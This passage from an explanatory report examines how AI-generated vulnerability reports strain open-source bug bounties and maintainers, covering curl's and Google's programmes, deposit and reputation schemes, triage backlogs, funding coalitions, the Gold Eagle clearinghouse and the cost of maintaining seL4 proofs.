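This cost can easily exceed the reward. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote a calculation by the security company Contrast Security about an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $72 an hour. At that rate, 40 hours of triage cost almost $2,900, more than twice what the curl project paid on average for each confirmed vulnerability.

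A false bug report costs its sender almost nothing. Without a penalty for false reports, even a 1 percent chance of a $1,000 bounty is worth $10 on average, which can be more than it costs to have a model write the report.

### The end of curl's paid programme

curl's bounty ran from April 2019 to 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, credits it with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, or roughly $1,150 each. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, supplied the money, but curl's own team did the triage. In earlier years more than 15 percent of submissions were confirmed vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent.

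Many of the bad reports described functions that did not exist or crashes that never happened. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 16 January. Some identified ordinary bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. Stenberg hoped that ending the rewards would remove the incentive to invent flaws.

The number of reports fell in the first two weeks of February. In March curl returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left, but still paid no bounties. By April Stenberg considered the false reports a solved problem (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). The share of reports that were confirmed was back at 15 to 16 percent, slightly above its 2024 level, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

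By the formula above, a valid report again cost curl about as much as it had before the flood. The total workload was still growing, however, because it depends on the number of reports:

total hours = number of reports × t.

In one week of October, about ten reports arrived each day. At two hours each, triage would take a small team 20 hours a day, and Stenberg says real cases take hours to days. Well-written reports can take longer to assess than obvious nonsense.

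His view of the reports has changed accordingly. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he writes that every one of the hundreds of reports in the preceding months involved AI, and that they are typically accurate but much too long. Models still have trouble telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. He rejects ignoring their reports because that would leave real flaws in place.

It isn't clear that dropping the rewards improved quality, because better models arrived at about the same time and other projects saw the same change. Money alone can't explain the earlier flood either. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports but had no comparable increase, according to HackerOne figures that Stenberg published in January.

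Those projects have since had trouble with payment too. InfoWorld reports that Node.js stopped paying bounties in spring 2026 when it lost its funding from the Internet Bug Bounty.

### Google's suspension

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its Open Source Software Vulnerability Rewards Program, which it had launched in 2022. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, reports that rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337 and that Google expects to provide an update in the first quarter of 2027, though it has not promised to reopen the programme then.

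The suspension has three exemptions:

- reports about the supply chain, such as stolen credentials that would let an attacker publish a false version of a package
- reports that Google received before 1 October
- some product vulnerabilities that fall under its cloud programme, as ITPro's *‘This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions’* notes

Google also paid less for reports in the suspended part. In a 2025 version of its price list, a product vulnerability in one of its most important projects earned $500 to $7,500, while a supply-chain compromise earned up to $31,337. Google therefore kept the category whose valid reports it values most.

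Google's experience seems to conflict with curl's, since most submissions to Google were still invalid months after curl's had improved. Google paid for reports and curl no longer did, which fits Stenberg's theory that rewards attract careless reports, but the programmes also differ in scope, fame and what they count as valid.

### Deposits and reputation

A refundable deposit would make false reports expensive. Suppose a reporter pays F, which the programme returns only if the report is valid, and a valid report earns B. A reporter who thinks the report has a chance s of being valid expects to gain

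s · B − (1 − s) · F,

which is positive only if s > F/(B + F). With curl's average reward of $1,150, a deposit of about $200 would discourage reports with less than a 15 percent chance. A person who believes a model's false claim would still pay, however, and a programme that keeps the deposits has a reason to reject valid reports.

Stenberg rejected an entry fee because international payments and refunds create work and because it would keep out some people with real findings. The objection is stronger for an unpaid programme, where B in the formula is zero. Even a reporter who is certain to be right then gains nothing, so the deposit puts off people who only want to help.

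Platforms can instead require reporters to have a record of valid reports. This doesn't burden honest regulars, but it excludes newcomers, and Maillart and colleagues' results suggest that a programme needs a steady supply of them. The curl project found HackerOne's reputation system and settings insufficient. A milder option is to limit each person's unfinished work. In October, curl restricted contributors to two open pull requests (proposed code changes) at a time, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026.

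### Reproductions and patches

Requiring a reproduction, meaning a program or input that triggers the flaw, helps most where the result can be checked automatically. A guest that captures the flag on a KVM host has broken isolation, so the report needs no long explanation. Bounties therefore suit hypervisors and sandboxes better than most software. The requirement also excludes real flaws that nobody has yet managed to exploit, which is why kvmCTF's lower tiers accept a memory error as proof.

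For a library like curl, a reproduction proves only that something unexpected happens. Models now supply good reproductions, but some of these combine options in ways that no real application would. Someone must still judge whether such a case is a vulnerability, and the part of t spent on that does not shrink. In March, Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports, such as a reproduction in its fuzzing service or a patch the project had already accepted, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). A little over six months later, it suspended product reports anyway.

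SecurityWeek reports that Chrome's programme also cut rewards, some to a tenth of what they were, and that a memory-safety flaw now earns a base reward of $500, or more if attackers can reach and exploit it. A full chain of exploits still earns up to $250,000. The cuts make mass reporting less profitable and keep the incentive for the hardest work, but the lowest rewards may no longer justify the time it takes to report a real flaw.

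Normal bug bounties don't pay for repairs, but some programs do. Google points researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, and the Internet Bug Bounty reserved 20 percent of its payments for repair. Software can also filter patches. Each proposed change to curl has to pass about 200 automated jobs before a person needs to look at it.

A patch can pass its tests and still be incorrect. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program following 'significant rise' in AI* cites a test by the software company 1Password in which 49.3 percent of AI-written patches left the flaw exploitable and 2.3 percent introduced a new security problem. A program that rewards accepted patches therefore still needs maintainers with time to review them.

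curl has chosen to share the work instead. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and repair them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says more than 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. He accepts that the policy gives attackers slightly longer to use these flaws before users receive a fix.

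## Paid maintainers and the repair of reported flaws

A reported flaw stays dangerous until a corrected version is running on the affected machines. Maintainers, the people who accept changes to a project and release it, do most of the work in between, and many of them are unpaid volunteers.

Suppose a researcher finds that an open-source library misreads certain web addresses, and the network proxy in the upload example uses that library to check destinations. The repair takes six steps:

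1. A maintainer reproduces the problem with the researcher's example.
2. The maintainer decides whether it is a vulnerability.
3. Someone writes a fix and tests it in private.
4. A second maintainer reviews the fix.
5. The project releases corrected versions and publishes an advisory.
6. The proxy's developers put the corrected library into a new release of the proxy, and the company installs it.

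Ulises Gascon, who helps JavaScript projects handle reports of security flaws, writes in Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* that the code change is usually small and that newcomers get stuck on the rest of the process. Maintainers of the library Lodash close about 95 percent of the reports they receive, many of which include a runnable example. GitHub provides a temporary private copy of a project for preparing the fix, but automated tests don't run there, so maintainers have to test by hand.

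The last step can take several rounds. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from six authors at the Association for Computing Machinery that applications combine many open-source components, each of which must be patched and released, one after another.

### The backlog

The number of open reports changes each month according to a simple rule. If B is the backlog at the start of the month, A the number of arrivals and C the number of completions, then

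B at the end = B + A − C.

OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, has seen A rise sharply. Its team told Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026 that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. OpenSSL gave no figure for the time each one takes. Assuming an average of six hours, the work has grown from

9 × 6 = 54 hours to 70 × 6 = 420 hours a month,

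or from a third of a full-time job to more than two and a half. A team with 180 hours a month could complete 30 messages. Its backlog would then grow by 40 a month and reach 240 after half a year. Even if the team doubled its hours, the backlog would still grow by 10 a month.

A long queue also leads to more reports, because different people can find the same flaw before it is repaired. AISLE reported the OpenSSL flaw mentioned earlier, and Anthropic reported the same flaw 63 days later. Reporters can reduce maintainers' work by supplying fixes. AISLE says that OpenSSL accepted its fixes for half of the flaws it found.

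When reports are closed as fast as they arrive, the average number open equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a report stays open. wolfSSL, a company that develops an encryption library, says its staff kept to their usual average of 36 hours from report to fix during a surge of AI-assisted reports. At 70 reports a month, a 36-hour average would leave three or four open at any time, while a 90-day average would leave about 210. wolfSSL had an advantage, though, because it had long been running AI scanners on its own code and, it says, received far fewer reports than other projects.

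In the earlier model of the race between attackers and defenders, if each side needs 100 days on average to find a flaw, cutting the repair time from 90 days to 36 hours lowers the attackers' chance of success from about 80 percent to about 51 percent. The wolfSSL figure doesn't include the time customers take to install the fix, so the real delay is longer.

### The slowest step

Each step has its own capacity, and the slowest one limits the whole process:

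flaws repaired per month = min(c₁, c₂, …, c₆),

where c₁ to c₆ are the numbers of reports that each step can handle in a month. If a project can write 30 fixes a month but review only 15, hiring another programmer just lengthens the queue for review.

The Drupal Association, which supports the website software Drupal, designed a grant to address this problem. Farriss explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that Drupal does not let engineers approve their own fixes, so a single full-time engineer would probably have produced findings faster than volunteers could review them. The association instead pays several people part-time. One writes fixes, two experienced members of the security team review them, and another maintains the systems that build and distribute Drupal.

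Releases can then become the slowest step. *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026) describes a November 2025 release that needed 39 separate sets of code changes and missed its scheduled window. Drupal's release managers estimate that six advisories across seven supported versions could require up to 86 sets, or about two per advisory in each version. Part of the reason is a 2011 rule that security releases start from the previous release rather than the latest code. This keeps unrelated changes out, but maintainers must then reconcile the security release with the latest code.

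WordPress, another system for building websites, also aims for faster releases in response to the rise in reports. Search Engine Journal's *WordPress Announces A Proactive Security Initiative* lists this goal alongside clearing the backlog and using AI to search for flaws. Companies sponsor some of the project's contributors.

### Who pays and who chooses the work

Few users of open-source software pay for it. According to Zorz, the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects depend on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million in 2024. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised the foundation $1.5 million in April 2026 as part of that project. This is about 63 percent of Apache's 2024 income, but it is a poor basis for permanent jobs unless Anthropic repeats it.

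The source of the money affects which flaws get attention:

| Way of paying | Who chooses the work | What happens when the money ends |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to a project | The project proposes it and the donor approves | Tools and fixes remain, but people go back to volunteering or leave |
| Engineer placed in a project's organisation | The organisation and the engineer, within a role the donor has defined | The organisation finds another donor or loses the engineer |
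| Public fund | The agency selects projects and agrees on tasks with them | Work continues only if the agency renews it or someone else pays |
| Company staff | The employer, usually with its customers in mind | The employer moves the staff to other work |

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is the best-known public fund. The federal government started it in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, and it commissions maintenance and improvements of widely used open-source software. The agency can pay for work on dull components that no company would sponsor, but its income depends on the federal budget.

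In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI promised a total of $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). Several of them make the models that now find so many flaws. At $200,000 per engineer per year, the assumption used earlier for proof specialists, the money would pay for about 62 years of one engineer's work. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, said in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem" that AI tools cause for security teams. But he praised the Open Source Security Foundation, one of the two bodies that manage the money, for having people who can help maintainers process reports.

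Money also cannot buy trusted reviewers quickly, because a new engineer has to learn the code and earn the project's trust. The attacker who put a backdoor in xz gained release rights by helping an overworked project, so maintainers have good reason to grant those rights slowly.

### Alpha-Omega's resident engineers

The other manager of the March grants is Alpha-Omega, the project that funded the FreeBSD audit. In May 2026 it began paying for Security Engineers in Residence, whom open-source organisations hire on contract to find flaws, check reports and help with repairs. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* lists 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems. Three of those ecosystems matter directly for isolating agents: the Linux kernel, which most sandboxes run on; FreeBSD, which includes the hypervisor bhyve; and Rust, the language Firecracker is written in.

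The FreeBSD Foundation is using AI to look for exploitable flaws, starting with the kernel, but people write every patch by hand. At the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), six researchers are working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues, or roughly 75 each. The engagements were initially for six months, and Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme for another six.

Alpha-Omega gives about 7,300 as the number of findings that the engineers validate, triage or remediate in six months. This is a projection. The engineers reported their activity in two-week survey rounds, and Alpha-Omega extrapolated from their answers. A fortnight is about a thirteenth of six months, so an unusually busy one would inflate the total considerably. The projection works out at

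7,300 / (26 engineers × 26 weeks) ≈ 11 findings per engineer per week,

which is plausible if many of them need only a quick assessment. The total combines rejected reports with repaired flaws, however, so nobody can use it as C in the backlog formula. Alpha-Omega also projects about 2,500 engagements with projects and 380 requests for support from maintainers, on the same basis.

Some of Alpha-Omega's other work prevents flaws instead of processing reports. Linux can run small programs inside the kernel through eBPF, which first checks that they are safe. The check can miss unsafe programs, and Alpha-Omega describes a new project that extends the kernel's memory-error detector to eBPF programs on x86 processors. A flaw in eBPF could be as serious for a container as the kernel flaws that Anthropic found.

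### Drupal's 256 advisories

Drupal has published unusually clear results, though it is not part of an agent's trusted computing base. Farriss (2026), in *256 Advisories in Five Months*, reports that Drupal issued 256 security advisories from June to October 2026, compared with 250 in the previous 30 months, a rise from about 8 a month to 51. It issued 28 in June, 74 in September and 106 in October. Each advisory is public, so anyone can check the count.

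The grant's share of this work is harder to determine. In the first six weeks, the funded team contributed to more than 10 published advisories and vulnerability records. It also resolved 10 security issues, while its proposal had promised at least 8 in six months. But volunteers continued their normal work throughout, and no comparable project without a grant exists to show what they would have achieved alone.

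The advisory count measures completed work, not remaining risk. A rise from 74 to 106 advisories could mean the team is clearing its backlog, or that reports are arriving faster and the backlog is growing too. Distinguishing these cases also requires the number of reports received and the number still open. Farriss expected the volume of incoming issues to keep growing.

An advisory does not guarantee a repair. On 10 June, Drupal's security team published several advisories like the one for *Brute force attack protection* (2026), an add-on whose maintainer had not fixed a critical flaw. The team marked the add-on as unsupported and invited someone else to take it over. Website owners who see the advisory can remove the add-on, but the flaw remains in every copy still in use.

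### Industry coalitions

Companies announced at least five joint efforts between May and July 2026, most in response to the rise in reports. None of the five appears to have published a count of repaired flaws that outsiders can check.

| Initiative | Organiser | What it offers | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Repaired packages for companies, including fixes for old versions | A service that supplies signed packages |
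| Athena | Chainguard | A shared pool of flaws, and private repairs for members | More than 40,000 flaws "processed" by early July, by its own account |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | A shared response team and a common disclosure process for open-source projects | A plan and a list of partners |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | FINOS, a financial-sector forum | Joint work on repairs | No published results found |
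| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | Open tools for finding flaws and defending systems | No published results found |

Lightwell is by far the largest, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers according to its sponsors. In its most specialised service, as described by Infosecurity Magazine, a customer reports a flaw in the exact software version it uses. Red Hat then assesses the flaw, writes a fix for that version, agrees the fix with the original project and delivers a signed package. This can protect a bank that can't easily move to a newer version. However, the customer's needs determine the order of repairs, and access was at first limited to founding partners.

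Chainguard doesn't explain what it means by processing a flaw. If the 40,000 are mostly unchecked findings from AI models, the figure is more comparable to the number of Glasswing candidates than to the number of Glasswing patches.

Athena's members also receive repaired packages before the public learns of the flaw. That gives them protection sooner, but each member is another place from which details could leak. If 25 members each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a given flaw, the chance of a leak would be

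1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22 percent.

Everyone outside the coalition would still be running the vulnerable version at that point. Chainguard says the coalition coordinates disclosure to the original projects, whose maintainers must then review the fix as they would any other.

### Gold Eagle

The US government started its own clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The White House (2026) promised to receive and patch flaws at unprecedented speed using the government's existing powers and resources, which suggests that there is no new budget for maintainers.

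Anyone can submit a report through VINCE, an online platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle concentrates on open-source software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA says the programme adds to existing private and community efforts rather than replacing them, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. SC Media reports that it coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them.

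Most of this concerns the first two steps of a repair. A clearinghouse would save maintainers work if it discarded duplicates and false reports, but it would lengthen the queue for review if it only passed on more valid ones. As of November 2026, there appeared to be no public count of flaws repaired through Gold Eagle, so nobody outside the government could tell which was happening.

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) pointed out in late July that the government had not explained how it would protect confidential reports or prioritize flaws. In August, the security expert Alex Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with industry instead of recreating what already existed. Sean Cairncross, who presented Gold Eagle when he was National Cyber Director, has since lost that post.

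Confidentiality matters because a central store of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. In November, hackers gained access to some Treasury systems, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. Cybernews does not connect the attack with Gold Eagle, but the attack makes it more important to know who can read the reports.

### Keeping proofs up to date

Verified code needs paid maintainers too, because a change to the code can break its proof even if the new code is correct. Suppose a programmer speeds up the hypervisor in the earlier examples by storing the number of free pages instead of counting them each time. The function `give` now needs one extra line to subtract one from that number. The proof needs a new invariant, that the stored number equals the number of pages marked FREE, and someone must prove that every function that assigns or releases a page preserves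 it.

The best public figures for seL4 come from its original developers. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues describe two changes made during the project:

| Change | Design and programming | Updating the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A new system call that combines several existing ones | One day | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

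At $200,000 per person-year, the first proof update would cost less than $4,000 and the second $300,000 to $400,000, so an average would not be useful. The figures are old. Better tools have since reduced some of the labour, but the proofs have grown to cover more properties and processors. A developer on the seL4 mailing list called predicting the cost of a new proof "a bit of a black art".

The same developer noted that seL4's verified code does not need changes to fix programming mistakes, a common reason for changing software. Most changes add features, improve performance or simplify the interface. Urgent repairs can still be necessary when an assumption about the hardware turns out to be false. If such a repair changes verified code, the developers must either release it before updating the proof or leave users exposed while they update it.

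Governments paid for most of the early work on seL4. Australian taxpayers funded the kernel's creation and continued support, according to microkerneldude's *The seL4 Foundation what and why* (2020), a post on Heiser's blog. US taxpayers, mostly through DARPA, later invested heavily in completing and extending the proofs, and HENSOLDT Cyber paid for the verification of the RISC-V version. According to the mailing list, anyone who wants an unplanned verified feature has to fund it. Funders therefore influence which processors get proofs, and a company that wants verified virtual machines on x86 servers may have to pay for that work itself.

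Raising money for routine maintenance is harder than raising it for a new feature. The seL4 Foundation's *Funding the next big steps for the seL4 project* explains that membership fees help maintain existing versions and share the cost of expensive verification work. The amounts have been modest. Minutes from October 2022 show that the Foundation had set aside $35,000 for infrastructure support and $35,000 to investigate an access-control model for the real-time kernel. The combined $70,000 would pay a specialist for about four months.

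seL4 lost a major funder in 2021, when Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, decided to wind up the Trustworthy Systems group, which maintained seL4 and its proofs. The seL4 Foundation appealed for money to take over the test machines and the immediate maintenance. A few months later, Heiser wrote in microkerneldude's *Where is seL4 heading* (2021) that the community had quickly replaced the lost base funding and that growing membership had increased the foundation's budget tenfold. He had an interest in reassuring users, but the new proofs announced in 2026 support his claim that the work would continue.

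Other organisations could take over because the kernel and its proofs were public. Amazon's own staff maintain the proofs of the Nitro Isolation Engine, and the company has a strong commercial reason to keep paying them. If Amazon stopped paying them, outsiders could not continue the work without the source code and the right to use it.
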